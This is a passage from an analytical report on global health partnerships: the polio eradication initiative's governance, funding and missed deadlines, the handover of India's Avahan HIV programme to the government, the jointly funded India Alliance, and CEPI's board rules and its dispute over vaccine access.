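| WHO | Runs the programme and supports campaigns and disease surveillance |
| Rotary, a network of service clubs | Raises money from members and lobbies governments |
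| CDC | Provides scientists, laboratory testing and American government money |
| UNICEF | Supplies vaccine and works to persuade parents to accept it |
| Gates Foundation | Gives large grants; chaired the board until the end of 2025 |
| Gavi | Pays for injected polio vaccine and helps to fund joint campaigns |

The GPEI has no legal identity, so one of its partners has to sign each contract. Donors mostly pay WHO and UNICEF, which spend the money under a shared budget. Coordination is closer than in parallel funding, but the money isn't held in a single account, as it would be in a pooled fund.

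The Polio Oversight Board approves the budget and strategy. It now has eight members: the six partners, Saudi Arabia, and a representative of the other donors, currently from the European Commission. Under its terms of reference (Polio Oversight Board, 2024), each member has one vote and a decision needs five votes in favour. Five members are enough to hold a vote, but if only five attend, they must all agree. When all eight attend, four can block a decision.

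A donor gets its own seat by committing an average of at least $100 million a year. Saudi Arabia's pledge of $500 million over five years exactly meets this minimum, so it would lose the seat if it reduced its commitment. The core partners keep their seats however much they pay. The CDC therefore still has a vote in the polio initiative, whereas the United States lost its seat at Gavi after making no pledge.

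GPEI describes national governments as the owners of the programme, yet no country where polio is endemic has a vote. An outside assessment, *Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) Governance Review* (Presern and Phillips, 2025), found that many participants saw this as a serious problem. It offered the board several remedies, including seats for affected countries. According to the Polio Oversight Board's *POB Response* (2025), the board chose only to invite these countries to its meetings more often. Recipient governments have far more power at the Global Fund, where they can block a decision by themselves.

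### Cases, spending and missed dates

In 1988 there were more than 350,000 cases of polio, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. By 2017 there were 22 cases of wild polio, and wild poliovirus now persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative had cost $22 billion by 2025, according to Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’*.

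Progress since 2017 has been uneven. Wild polio cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024. They fell to 52 in 2025, according to Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (2026). The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reported 48 cases for 2026 by late October. Afghanistan had 42 cases by then, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026).

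Most children with polio now catch a virus descended from the oral vaccine. In 2024, 463 of the 562 children with polio lived outside the two endemic countries, according to the Independent Monitoring Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025). Vaccine-derived polio has since declined, including in Africa in 2026 (Paul, 2026, *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*).

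| Plan or decision | Date for stopping wild polio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Assembly, 1988 | 2000 | Missed |
| Plan for 2004–2008 | End of 2005 | Missed |
| Plan for 2010–2012 | End of 2012 | Missed |
| Plan for 2013–2018 | End of 2014 | Missed |
| Strategy for 2022–2026 | End of 2023 | Missed |
| Board decision, October 2023 | Low season of 2024 | Missed |
| Current target | 2026 | Cases still occurring in October |

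The October 2023 date comes from minutes of the Polio Oversight Board (2023). The current date comes from WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), which also gives 2028 as the date for stopping outbreaks of type 2 vaccine-derived virus. The GPEI counts as durable because it has outlasted its original term and many changes of leadership, but it has not yet achieved its goal.

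### Why the end point is hard to give up

Eradication is a single end point, which helps keep the coalition together. Partners that disagree about much else in global health can all measure progress by counting cases, and none wants to be the one that left just before the end. Eradication would also save money permanently, because countries could eventually stop paying for polio campaigns.

But the promise of permanent savings makes it hard to stop pursuing eradication. Suppose, using invented figures, that finishing would take three more years at $800 million a year, while keeping polio at a low level would cost $300 million a year for ever. Finishing would cost $2.4 billion, as much as eight years of control, so it looks like the better buy. If the virus is still circulating three years later and experts again expect to need three more years, the calculation will give the same answer, as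 it will every time the date slips.

The calculation underestimates the cost of finishing if the forecast is too optimistic. If the programme had only a one-in-ten chance of finishing in each three-year period, the expected cost of finishing would be $24 billion, as much as 80 years of control. This comparison would not settle whether to continue, because it leaves out the children whom a control programme would fail to protect. The money already spent should not affect that decision, but a record of missed dates should, because it is evidence of how likely the programme is to finish on time.

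The partners also disagree about when the coalition should end. In 2017 they agreed to dissolve it once the world was certified polio-free, but large vaccine-derived outbreaks later complicated the task. According to the Polio Oversight Board's December minutes (2025), Rotary and WHO wanted to keep the current structure until experts had certified the end of every type of poliovirus. The Gates Foundation and UNICEF preferred to change it earlier, once type 2 vaccine-derived polio was certified as ended, though UNICEF was flexible. The CDC and the donor governments had no settled position, so the board postponed the decision.

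### Rotary's match with the Gates Foundation

Rotary had been raising money for polio vaccine since 1985, before the GPEI existed. In 2007 the Gates Foundation gave Rotary $100 million, and Rotary promised to raise the same amount over three years. The foundation paid first, so it relied on Rotary to keep that promise. In 2009 the foundation added $255 million, and Rotary doubled its target to $200 million. Rotary reached that target in early 2012, ahead of the deadline.

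The Gates Foundation adds $2 for every $1 that Rotary raises, up to $50 million a year from Rotary. The two organizations renewed these terms in 2025 for another three years.

| Rotary raises in a year | Gates adds | Total for polio |
|---|---|---|
| $40m | $80m | $120m |
| $50m | $100m | $150m |
| $60m | $100m | $160m |

Rotary's members have a strong reason to raise $50 million, since falling $10 million short would cost the programme $30 million. Beyond that point this incentive disappears, because another $10 million from Rotary adds only $10 million.

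The match probably raises Rotary's own giving, because a club that collects $1,000 can tell its members that the programme will receive $3,000. Its effect on Gates's giving is less clear, because polio is one of the foundation's main priorities and it might have spent much of the money on polio anyway. The totals also leave out a benefit of the match, which is that fundraising keeps Rotary's members involved, and they lobby parliaments for much larger sums. The match does not give Gates extra votes, since both organisations already have one each.

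### The 2016 vaccine switch

The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live viruses, which vaccinated children can pass to others. This does little harm where most people are immune, but if many are not, the vaccine virus can circulate for months and regain the ability to paralyse. The injected vaccine avoids this risk because it contains killed virus, but it is less effective at stopping the virus from spreading through the gut.

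The original oral vaccine covered three types of poliovirus. Nobody had found wild type 2 since 1999, and a global commission declared it eradicated in 2015, but the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing most of the vaccine-derived outbreaks. The GPEI therefore had good reason to remove that part.

In April and May 2016, about 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 only. They switched within two weeks of each other because type 2 vaccine virus from a country still using it could have infected children in a country that had stopped. The plan relied on vaccination campaigns beforehand to raise immunity, a dose of injected vaccine for young children, and a stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine to stop any outbreaks that followed.

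Some of the earlier campaigns missed too many children, and manufacturers could not supply enough injected vaccine. Children born after the switch had little protection against type 2, and when health workers used the stockpiled vaccine to stop one outbreak, they sometimes started another. The Independent Monitoring Board puts the reproduction number for this effect at 1.4. At that rate, ten outbreaks would lead to 14 more, followed by rounds of about 20 and 27.

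A draft evaluation that the GPEI commissioned, made public in 2024, called the switch "an unqualified failure". It found that type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children and cost more than $1.8 billion to fight. The old vaccine would also have caused some cases, so the switch did not cause all of this harm, but the outbreaks were far larger than the switch's planners had expected.

The coalition corrected part of the mistake. It helped develop a more stable type 2 vaccine, which countries began using in 2021. They have given nearly two billion doses, and the new vaccine is 75–80% less likely to start outbreaks, which brings the reproduction number below one. The GPEI also deserves credit for commissioning such a blunt evaluation, but the evaluation was published eight years after the switch. Reversing the switch would also have been hard, because many countries would have had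 to act together again to restore the old vaccine safely.

Several of Presern and Phillips's interviewees linked the switch to a tendency towards "group think". They described the GPEI as something of an inside club. WHO's polio director runs the programme and also chairs the Strategy Committee, which is supposed to question the programme's progress. In 2020, reviewers recommended an independent chair. In 2025, Presern and Phillips still saw advantages in having one but thought the partners would not accept the change. The board kept WHO as chair and agreed to revisit the question after six months.

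### The Independent Monitoring Board

The coalition's main outside critic is the Independent Monitoring Board (IMB), a small group of public health experts that first met in December 2010. According to The Communication Initiative, the GPEI created it under pressure from supporters who were unhappy with slow progress and wanted more openness. The IMB questions countries and partners and publishes its findings without showing the programme a draft, but it has no control over money or appointments.

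The IMB's criticism has sometimes changed decisions. In 2012 it urged the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, to treat polio as an emergency, and the assembly did so that May. More recently, the IMB asked for the people in charge of routine immunisation to have a larger role in the Strategy Committee. In November 2025 the oversight board agreed that the immunisation directors of WHO and UNICEF should have a standing invitation to the committee's meetings.

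The IMB has had less success when questioning the strategy itself. In 2023 it warned that the programme would very probably miss its deadline for wild polio, and it did. The IMB also warned against focusing too narrowly on the few places that seemed to matter most. The programme stopped classing some Pakistani areas as endemic after they appeared free of the virus, but the virus returned to Karachi, Peshawar and Quetta. The IMB now cites emerging research suggesting that COVID-19 restrictions, rather than better campaigns, explain most of the earlier improvement.

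In July 2024 the IMB asked the Strategy Committee whether it had a "plan B" and got no clear answer, though WHO's head of polio conceded, "We can't just keep going on and on." Three months later the Polio Oversight Board (2024) extended the existing strategy to 2029.

The IMB also objects that funding continues regardless of results. Funding for the endemic countries stayed at about $300 million a year for at least five years, which one participant called the "curse of affluence". The programme has agreed to examine how it might link money to performance. This is hard because cutting funds to a district where vaccinators miss children could leave even more children unvaccinated.

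Dawn reported that the board had adopted another IMB proposal, to make WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region responsible for stopping wild polio. The December 2025 minutes, however, record support only for a stronger regional role and state that accountability should stay with countries. The board has also promised to publish formal replies to the IMB's reports, which will make it easier to tell which advice it has refused.

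### WHO's dependence on polio money

In 2016–17 polio accounted for about a fifth of WHO's planned budget, and polio funding paid for more than 1,000 of its staff. Member states' compulsory contributions covered less than a fifth of WHO's spending at the time, so the agency relied on voluntary contributions, most of them earmarked. The polio eradication campaign attracted these unusually well because it had a clear goal and Rotary's lobbyists supported it.

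The polio money also helped to pay for routine immunisation, laboratories, outbreak response and humanitarian relief in the poorest countries, according to the Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board's *The lost art of future-proofing* (2025). In 2014, for example, Nigeria used its polio emergency centre and staff to stop an Ebola outbreak. WHO gained a field network that it could not have afforded from its general budget, but the donors' interest in polio determined where many of the network's staff worked.

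In 2016 measles killed about 90,000 people, while there were 37 cases of wild polio. Because of the earmarks, WHO could not simply move polio money to measles, even if its own experts had wanted to. Defenders of the spending can fairly reply that polio was so rare because of the vaccination campaigns, and that eradication always requires a lot of money for the last few cases. The stronger objection to the earmarks is that they let governments rely on funding that was always meant to be temporary for basic disease surveillance.

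Planning for that end has gone badly. The transition board monitoring it found that most priority countries still rely heavily on WHO for surveillance. Seven had completed plans, but several of these had little government support and some dated from 2021. A shortage of money is only part of the reason for the delay. Polio staff may see integration with other services as a threat to their careers, and ministers get more credit for a visible polio campaign than for laboratory surveillance that detects no cases. WHO moved polio work in lower-risk countries into its general budget in 2022, but it has since had to cut that budget too.

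### Less money and a divided American role

The United States announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw from WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The American government had given the polio programme more than $4 billion since 1988. Its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for surveillance and trained thousands of health workers, closed in July 2025. The CDC still had polio money from Congress but could no longer give it to WHO, and withdrew its staff from WHO's offices. The IMB put the resulting American shortfall at $133 million for 2025.

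The lost expertise may be harder to replace than the money, because the CDC's specialised laboratory was central to identifying polioviruses from around the world. The IMB reported that the programme seemed to have lost access to the laboratory. However, a CDC representative took part in the board's December meeting alongside the head of WHO, and said the agency would continue to work with the partners.

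In September 2025 the Polio Oversight Board (2025) approved a budget of $786 million for 2026, a cut of $323 million, or 29%. The budget protected campaigns in Afghanistan and Pakistan but reduced outbreak response from $438 million to $300 million. It also cut staff and surveillance and removed planned campaigns to raise immunity before outbreaks. The donors' representative warned that cutting surveillance and outbreak response together could mean finding outbreaks later and paying more to stop them.

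The programme was then $1.7 billion short of the $6.9 billion it needed for 2022 to 2029. At a pledging event in Abu Dhabi that December, donors promised $1.9 billion, of which about $1.2 billion was new. If all the new money arrives and counts towards the gap, the programme still has to raise about $500 million. It may have to raise more, because Britain has since decided to end its direct funding, according to *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026).

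### Control instead of eradication

In 2006 Isao Arita, who had led WHO's smallpox eradication unit, argued in *Science* with Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner that the world should consider controlling polio instead of eradicating it. Smallpox had been easier to eradicate, because almost everyone infected with it had visible symptoms and one dose of vaccine usually protected them. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, so the virus can spread widely before anyone is paralysed. Under a control policy, countries would vaccinate children routinely, respond to outbreaks and spend the rest of the money on other diseases.

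Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied in *The Lancet* in 2007 with a model of polio control. They found that cheap control could allow about 200,000 cases of paralysis a year in poor countries, while control that kept cases low would cost more over time than eradication. They also warned that wavering would be costly, because even a small drop in vaccination could cause large outbreaks.

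The return of polio to Pakistan's cities in 2024 supports that warning, since it happened while the programme was still spending heavily. It also supports the critics, because that spending did not stop the virus. Thompson and Tebbens compared control with an eradication effort that succeeds, so their result is less informative about one that continues for decades without succeeding.

The main obstacles now are political, and more money alone would not remove any of them. In southern Afghanistan, the authorities forbid house-to-house vaccination and exclude women from the work, so vaccinators never reach many children. Some participants told the IMB that the programme had become a source of income for the Afghan government, which might have little reason to finish it. Afghan health officials attribute this year's rise in cases to the return of refugees from Pakistan.

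The 2026 plan already retreats partly from eradication. It still aims to stop wild polio quickly, but accepts a "phased elimination" of type 2 vaccine-derived virus, which has recently paralysed far more children than wild polio. A deliberate move towards control might put more money into routine immunisation with injected vaccine, whereas the current cuts have mainly been driven by the shortage of funds. The IMB has noted that nobody has systematically studied how far preventive vaccination would pay for itself by avoiding outbreaks. Without such a study, the partners cannot tell whether the campaigns they cut from the 2026 budget would have saved them money.

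## Two arrangements with the Indian government, Avahan and the India Alliance

Avahan was an HIV prevention programme in India that the Gates Foundation started in 2003 and paid for alone. In 2006 the foundation and the Indian government agreed that the government would eventually take it over, and the handover ran from 2009 to 2012. The polio partners, by contrast, still disagree about when to end their coalition. The India Alliance is a charity that funds biomedical researchers. Wellcome and the Indian government's Department of Biotechnology have paid for it jointly since 2008, at first in equal shares.

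### Avahan before the handover

India's HIV epidemic was concentrated among sex workers and their clients, men who have sex with men, and people who inject drugs. To reach these groups, the Gates Foundation committed $258 million to Avahan for 2004 to 2009, according to *Community Mobilisation and Empowerment Interventions as Part of HIV Prevention*. Avahan worked in four southern and western states (Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu) and two in the north-east (Manipur and Nagaland).

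The foundation contracted a large charity in each state, called a state lead partner, which contracted local organisations. Together, these local organisations ran about 200 programmes in more than 600 towns. Peer educators gave out condoms and talked to people about safer sex. Clinics treated sexually transmitted infections and often other illnesses, and community groups helped members who faced violence or harassment.

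By December 2008 Avahan was making monthly contact with more than 75% of the female sex workers it aimed to reach, according to *Optimal Allocation of Resources in Female Sex Worker Targeted HIV Prevention Interventions*. More than 430,000 people at risk of HIV visited its clinics between 2005 and 2009, and the rate at which the clinics diagnosed sexually transmitted infections fell substantially, according to *Evaluation of the Avahan HIV prevention initiative in India*.

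### How many infections did it prevent?

Ng and colleagues estimated that Avahan prevented 100,178 new HIV infections between 2003 and 2008. If they were right, the foundation committed roughly $2,600 for each infection prevented. The estimate is much less certain than such an exact figure suggests. *Evaluating AVAHAN's design, implementation and impact* accepts that critics can question its data and methods, but finds the wider evidence convincing because condom use rose while infections fell among the groups Avahan served.

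It is hard to know what would have happened without Avahan. The government was paying for similar work, and by 2009 it had about 1,200 local programmes, six times as many as Avahan. Some of the fall in infections may be due to the government's work, or to an epidemic that was already slowing.

Comparing districts with and without Avahan doesn't fully solve this problem. *Condom use and prevalence of syphilis and HIV among female sex workers* reports that Avahan chose its districts in consultation with state governments, to complement their own prevention work. If the states concentrated on the other districts, infections would have fallen there too, and the comparison would understate Avahan's effect. The comparison would overstate it if Avahan got the districts where the states were already doing well. Avahan very probably prevented many infections, but the evidence does not support a precise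 number.

### Three rounds of transfer

The 2006 agreement was a memorandum between the foundation and the National AIDS Control Organisation (NACO), the government's AIDS agency. A second memorandum in 2009 set a timetable and divided the responsibilities. The government quadrupled its own HIV funding, as it had promised, so it could afford to take over Avahan's work.

NACO replaced the foundation as funder and national manager, and agencies called State AIDS Control Societies replaced the lead partners. Mostly the same local organisations kept providing the services, now under government contracts.

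Before its transfer, each local programme had to adopt the government's norms for budgets, staffing, reporting and supplies. Many cut salaries, and some cut staff. They also spent less on training, travel and meetings. Higher literacy requirements made it harder to employ people from the communities the programmes served. Clients had to go to government clinics, which offered HIV tests and treatment for sexually transmitted infections but not the general health care that many had received from Avahan. Lead partners sometimes persuaded state officials to relax the norms to protect workers' pay.

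Bennett, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*, followed the handover while it was happening.

| Year | Share of local programmes | Preparation before transfer | Reserve supplies | Managers who said the transfer went smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10% | 1–3 months | None planned | No survey |
| 2011 | 20% | 6 months on average | In two states | 79% |
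| 2012 | 70% | 9 months on average | For all programmes | 93% |

The first round went badly. Government contracts often arrived months late, which left programmes short of cash and supplies. Some peer educators did not know a transfer was taking place. In one state, the government told the lead partner to stop working with the programmes it had just handed over, so the programmes lost their most experienced source of help.

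These mistakes affected only a tenth of the local programmes, because the foundation was still running the others. The foundation then had two years to prepare for the next round. The lead partners appointed transition managers, and the foundation and the government agreed in advance who would support programmes after their transfer. By 2012 every programme had a standard package of support for the following 12 months.

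### What survived and what weakened

Bennett and her colleagues surveyed the managers of 80 local programmes in Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu just before transfer. The sample consisted of all 27 programmes from the 2011 round and 53 of the 155 from the 2012 round. The evaluation began too late to survey the 2009 round. About a year after transfer, the researchers surveyed 70 programmes again. They also studied 15 programmes in detail, through interviews with staff and officials and group discussions with people who used the services. One of the evaluation's seven authors worked for the government's Department of AIDS Control, so it was not wholly independent of the new funder.

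*The Avahan Transition* (Ozawa, Singh and colleagues, 2016), a second paper from the same evaluation, found no significant change in the main services in the six months after transfer. Peer educators contacted about 74% of the people they aimed to reach each month, and programmes gave out about 38 condoms per person. But many programmes still had reserve supplies during this period, and the foundation was still paying for extra support, so the figures do not show how the services did once both had run out.

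Budgets fell at 63% of the programmes, and funding became less reliable. Three in ten programmes ran out of condoms or medicines within a few months, and more than half had a cash-flow problem in the first year. Managers also found it harder to move money between budget lines or carry it over to the next period. None of the managers who reported a change in flexibility thought it was an improvement.

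But most managers who noticed a change in supervision, the use of data or the monitoring of peer educators considered it an improvement. This suggests that a foundation-run programme is not necessarily better managed than a government one, although these managers had some reason not to criticise the agency that now paid them.

The people who used the services were less positive. Many resented what they saw as a narrow focus on HIV testing and missed the general health care. Cutting the small sums for tea and refreshments did surprising damage to morale. Transgender people and men who have sex with men lost most from the change, because efforts to reduce stigma at government clinics had worked better for female sex workers. The foundation paid for three more years of limited support for community groups, but their longer-term funding remained uncertain.

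Avahan's services count as durable because they outlasted their first funding term and the loss of their only funder. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured coverage only until six months after transfer.

### Did preparation make the difference?

Ozawa and colleagues turned the first survey into a measure of *transition readiness*, with 15 items each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. On the budget item, for example, a programme scored 0 if it still used its Avahan budget, 1 if it had made some changes and 2 if it fully followed government guidelines. Other items covered links with government clinics and whether staff knew about the transfer. The average score was 24.3 out of 30, or 81%.

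Programmes that scored higher on readiness later contacted a larger share of the people they served and gave out more condoms per person. One of the 15 items in the score was how many people a programme already contacted regularly, so the score partly overlaps with the result it is meant to predict. The overlap is less of a concern because readiness also predicted how well programmes did compared with their own results in the six months before transfer.

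Well-run organisations may have both prepared better and kept their services going, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Nobody assigned programmes at random to more or less preparation, and the researchers had no comparison group. The government took little interest in the evaluation, which made it difficult to get data on the programmes it had always controlled. Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot show that preparation caused the smoother transfers. The improvement between 2009 and 2012 fits the idea that preparation helped, but trust between the two sides was also growing.

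The second survey measured *institutionalisation*, meaning how far programmes kept Avahan's management practices after transfer. Readiness did not predict this at all. The two scales partly conflict, because programmes scored well on readiness by adopting government procedures and on institutionalisation by continuing to work as Avahan had. For example, a programme gained readiness points by switching early to the government's supply system, but lost institutionalisation points if late government deliveries then interrupted its supplies. A foundation planning a similar exit may have to give up some of its methods to keep the services.

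### A charity with two equal funders

The India Alliance needed no such handover, because the government helped fund it from the start. It opened on 9 September 2008 as a charitable trust registered in India, with £160 million, half from each of its two funders, according to *Wellcome Trust / DBT India Alliance*, a profile by Khoj, an arts organisation the Alliance has supported. Both funders pay the charity, which makes the awards, so it is a pooled fund whose contributors match each other.

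Most of the India Alliance's early awards were fellowships for individual scientists. In 2019 a fellowship in basic science lasted five years and was worth up to ₹1.7 crore (€216,000) for an early-career researcher or up to ₹4.5 crore (€573,000) for a senior one, according to India Alliance (2019). These sums covered the fellow's salary as well as their experiments, so a funding shortfall could have left a fellow without an income.

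DORA's *Funding Decisions at the Wellcome Trust/DBT India Alliance* (2018), an interview with Shahid Jameel, then the alliance's chief executive, explains how it chose fellows:

1. Applicants sent a letter of intent and a CV, and the alliance's staff decided whom to invite to apply in full.
2. Leading scientists outside India reviewed the full applications.
3. The strongest candidates went to an interview before the final decision.

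Applicants competed only with people at a similar career stage. Jameel said India had plenty of excellent reviewers, but its scientific community was small enough that they might easily be judging a colleague or a colleague's student. Foreign review reduces that risk and makes it harder for Indian officials to steer awards towards a favoured institution. Some local discretion remained, since the staff turned down some applicants before any outside scientist read their proposals.

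### From equal shares to two-thirds

The government has paid twice as much as Wellcome since the second phase.

| Phase | Years of new awards | Department of Biotechnology | Wellcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008/09–2018/19 | £80m | £80m | 1:1 |
| Second | 2019/20–2023/24 | ₹728 crore | ₹364 crore | 2:1 |
| Third | 2025/26–2030/31 | ₹1,000 crore | ₹500 crore | 2:1 |

India's cabinet approved the third phase in October 2025. It is worth about $175 million in all, which works out to ₹250 crore for each year of new awards, 14% more than in the second phase. Inflation since 2019 has probably exceeded that increase. The figures for the second phase come from BioSpectrum India's *Cabinet approves extension of Biomedical Research Career Programme* (2019), and the figures for the third come from PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Phase III of Biomedical Research Career Programme (BRCP)*.

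The 2:1 ratio gives Wellcome more leverage for each rupee it pays, even though the government seems to have the stronger position. If both funders hold strictly to the ratio, a ₹10 crore cut by Wellcome now costs the alliance ₹30 crore, while a government cut of the same size costs it ₹15 crore. Under the old equal match, either cut would have cost ₹20 crore. The new ratio therefore protects the alliance a little better against shortfalls from the Department of Biotechnology, which often spends less than its original budget, but leaves it more vulnerable if Wellcome changes its mind.

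The timing of the government's approvals is also a risk. The second phase was due to end in March 2024, 18 months before the cabinet approved the third. Wellcome could have decided sooner, but it needed the government's approval to start a jointly funded phase.

The new terms do protect researchers who already have awards. The approval covers payments until 2037/38, seven years after the last new awards, so a five-year fellowship starting in 2030/31 should finish within that period, though the department's share will still depend on annual budgets.

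The alliance counts as durable because it has outlasted its first ten-year term and the 2014 change of government in India. Neither funder has left, so it is unknown whether one would continue without the other.

### What happened to the fellows

One of the alliance's main aims was to develop scientific leaders for India. By June 2019 it had made 351 awards, and 35 of 42 former fellows were living in India. Only five of 131 current fellows planned to move abroad, although 28% were undecided. The alliance called this evidence of "brain gain".

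The numbers are encouraging but are weak evidence of the fellowships' effect. People who apply for a fellowship based in India are more likely than most to want to stay there, and the 42 former fellows were a small early group. A better test would be to compare successful applicants with those who were narrowly rejected. If 80% of the narrowly rejected applicants also lived in India, the fellowships would have made little difference to where people settled, though they might still have improved the fellows' research.

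The alliance also reported that its research was cited more often than other Indian biomedical research. It called this an external assessment, but the analysis came from a group at Wellcome, which was paying half the alliance's costs. Selection is also a problem here, since a programme that picks the strongest applicants should expect their papers to be cited more than average.

In August 2023 the funders sought an outside organisation to carry out a fuller evaluation. India Alliance's *DBT Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023) asks for comparisons with similar programmes, a cost-benefit analysis and evidence on fellows' career progress, building on a 2019 assessment. The work was to take no more than three months, and the alliance and the department would help settle the survey questions. Bidders had to send their proposals to the alliance's own chief executive.

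The government used simpler measures when it explained the third phase to the public. The Press Information Bureau's *Shaping India’s Next Frontiers in Science Through Biomedical Research Careers* (2025) reports that the first two phases cost ₹2,388 crore and funded 721 research grants. It also lists 90 national and international honours from the second phase, but does not compare fellows' careers with anyone else's.

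### What the government gained by paying more

At Avahan, whoever paid the running costs set the rules. Once the government was paying, it set salaries, staffing and the range of services by its own norms, and state officials decided how far the foundation's partners could work with the programmes.

The foundation had its most lasting influence before it left, when its staff worked closely with NACO on the guidelines for the national AIDS programme, drawing on lessons from Avahan. These guidelines applied to the government's 1,200 local programmes as well as the 200 it took over from Avahan.

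Any shift in control of the India Alliance is harder to see because the alliance did not change hands. Neither Wellcome's announcement of the 2:1 ratio nor the cabinet's 2025 statement mentions a change in its governance. At UK Biobank, the founders kept equal powers even after one began to pay far more, so a larger government share need not bring more votes.

The purpose of the money has changed more visibly. The alliance began by backing individual scientists, while the third phase has targets that tie it to national policy. These are to train more than 2,000 students and postdoctoral researchers, increase support for women by 10–15%, do more in smaller cities, and bring 25–30% of the collaborative projects close to the stage at which a technology works in the laboratory. The cabinet's list of schemes includes early-career and intermediate fellowships but no longer senior ones.

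The government's larger share may explain some of this, but Wellcome also agreed to the new phase, and several of the aims are older than the targets. By 2019 women already held a third of the alliance's awards, and a quarter of awards had gone to institutions less than ten years old. The technology target departs more clearly from earlier aims. If reviewers start to prefer projects that can meet it, the government will have gained influence over who receives the money without another vote.

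## CEPI, a pooled fund for epidemic vaccines

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases that offer little prospect of profit. Its founders, like those of the India Alliance, include Wellcome and the Indian government. CEPI's funders have a third of the votes on its board but can block any single investment of more than $100 million. In 2020 CEPI began backing COVID-19 vaccines within two weeks of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. It was much less successful at getting doses to poor countries, because rich countries bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers.

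### The Ebola vaccine that came too late

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. Canadian government scientists had shown about a decade earlier that an experimental vaccine protected monkeys, but nobody had tested it in people, partly because it had almost no commercial market. The trial that showed the vaccine worked began in Guinea in March 2015, when the epidemic was already fading. A trial in Liberia could not measure protection because too few people were still catching the disease.

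If someone had paid for safety tests and a small stock of doses before the epidemic, the decisive trial could have started months earlier. The idea of a fund for this work gained momentum at a WHO meeting in Oslo in October 2015 (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023, *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*). Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum launched CEPI at Davos in 2017. By 2019 it had secured about $750 million, mainly for diseases that WHO considered likely to cause epidemics.

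### What the investors control

CEPI is a non-profit association under Norwegian law. Its *Articles of Association* (2025) provide for 12 voting board members. Governments and international organisations that invest in CEPI choose three of them, foundations choose one, and the board elects the other eight as independent members. WHO and the chair of CEPI's Scientific Advisory Committee attend without a vote.

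Everyone who contributes to CEPI's general fund can join its Investors Council. The council's main powers are to elect the four investor members of the board and to veto large investments.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Choosing and ending projects, within delegated limits | A management board that reports to CEPI's leadership |
| An investment of up to $50m | A committee of the board can approve it |
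| A single investment of more than $100m | The Investors Council, then the board |
| Borrowing, a merger or the sale of CEPI's assets | Nine of the 12 board members |
| Changing the articles or dissolving CEPI | Two-thirds of all board and council members, including a majority of the independents and a majority of the council |
| Distributing CEPI's assets after dissolution | Every board and council member |

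The eight independent members can pass an ordinary board vote without any investor's support, but the four investor members can together block a merger or new borrowing, because the other eight votes are too few to approve either. The $50 million limit comes from committee rules that CEPI (2026) approved in March.

CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) require two majorities on the council to approve a large investment. Each investor has one vote, and the investors in favour must also account for more than half of the money committed. Contributions from earlier funding periods count at half their value, so an investor that gave $200 million in an earlier period and $100 million in the current one counts as having committed $200 million. A few large funders can block an investment that most members want, but they can't approve one without support from smaller funders.

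In 2022 Gates and Wellcome together pledged $300 million to CEPI, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. Japan alone pledged the same amount, and Britain pledged £160 million ($211 million). The two foundations contributed 37% of these pledges combined, and a smaller share of the whole campaign, because other donors pledged too. The foundations would probably need allies to block an investment.

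By November 2020 CEPI had invested $1.1 billion in COVID-19 vaccines, more than it had secured for all diseases by 2019. Some of the new money was earmarked, including public donations made through a UN Foundation appeal. Only contributions to the general fund earn a seat on the council, so a donor who insists on an earmark gives up formal influence over everything else.

The foundations' seat on CEPI's board rotates. Katey Owen of the Gates Foundation has succeeded Alex Pym of Wellcome, who held it for two years (Rogers, *Global health leaders join CEPI's Board and expert groups*). Whoever holds the seat must act in CEPI's interests, just as Wellcome's appointee to UK Biobank must act in UK Biobank's.

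Wellcome and the Gates Foundation must keep funding CEPI to keep their powers there. An investor whose funding agreement ends loses its council vote and can normally stay as an observer for no more than six months. If its representative sits on the board, it also loses that seat unless it signs a new agreement within three months. By contrast, the Gates Foundation could stop paying Gavi and keep its vote there.

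The board must consult the scientific advisers, but they cannot direct or veto its decisions. Under rules from CEPI (2018), the advisers worked with the investment committee on the vaccine portfolio. The management board makes most decisions about individual projects, so the investors have more say over a few very large awards than over the many small ones that determine which vaccines reach that stage.

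### The dispute over access

CEPI's board approved a detailed access policy in February 2017. Lawyers from WHO, Wellcome and MSF had helped develop it, and it included enforceable commitments on prices and intellectual property, according to MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019). The policy was meant to ensure that people in poor countries could afford any vaccine that public and charitable money had helped create.

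Companies objected. CEPI later described the policy as overly prescriptive and a barrier to potential partners, according to KFF's *MSF, CEPI Exchange Comments Regarding Access To CEPI-Supported Vaccines*. In December 2018 the board replaced the policy with a two-page statement of principles. Vaccines would go first to the populations that needed them to end an outbreak, "regardless of ability to pay", but the statement did not specify how contracts should achieve this.

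MSF had helped set up CEPI, and its international president, Joanne Liu, sat on the board until 2018. During the revision, MSF proposed that independent experts review every contract with a company. In March 2019, just before a board meeting in Tokyo, it called the new policy "vague, toothless and weak" in a published letter. It objected that CEPI had moved the detailed rules into secret guidance for its staff, which left outsiders with no standard for judging a contract.

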